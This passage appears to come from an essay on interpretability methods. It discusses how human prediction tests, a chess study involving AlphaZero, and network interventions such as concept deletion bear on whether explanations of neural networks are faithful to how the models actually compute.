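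Asking people to predict the classifier's answers to new images, with the explanation hidden, is a better test. Those who succeed have learned a rule that agrees with the classifier on images of that kind. This supports behavioural faithfulness, but the rule may still be wrong about how the classifier reaches its answers. Suppose the classifier answers "wolf" whenever the background is bright. Someone who learned that it answers "wolf" when there is snow would predict just as well until the test included other bright backgrounds, such as a white beach.

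The chess study didn't measure whether the grandmasters played better separately from whether they predicted AlphaZero better. It counted their answers as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, so higher scores amount to better play only because AlphaZero is the stronger player. People can also act better because of an explanation that is false about the model, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation highlights.

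None of the three kinds of test can show that a model goes through the steps in an explanation. The evidence that models do this came from changing the networks, by deleting concepts in *FaCT* and by strengthening known themes in AlphaZero. A convincing study would combine such changes with a prediction test on people, using the same explanation for both. *FaCT* comes close, but its volunteers only rated the concepts. Gao and colleagues did both with their bracket-counting circuit, but they made the predictions themselves. Their success therefore doesn't show that other people could learn to predict the model from the explanation.
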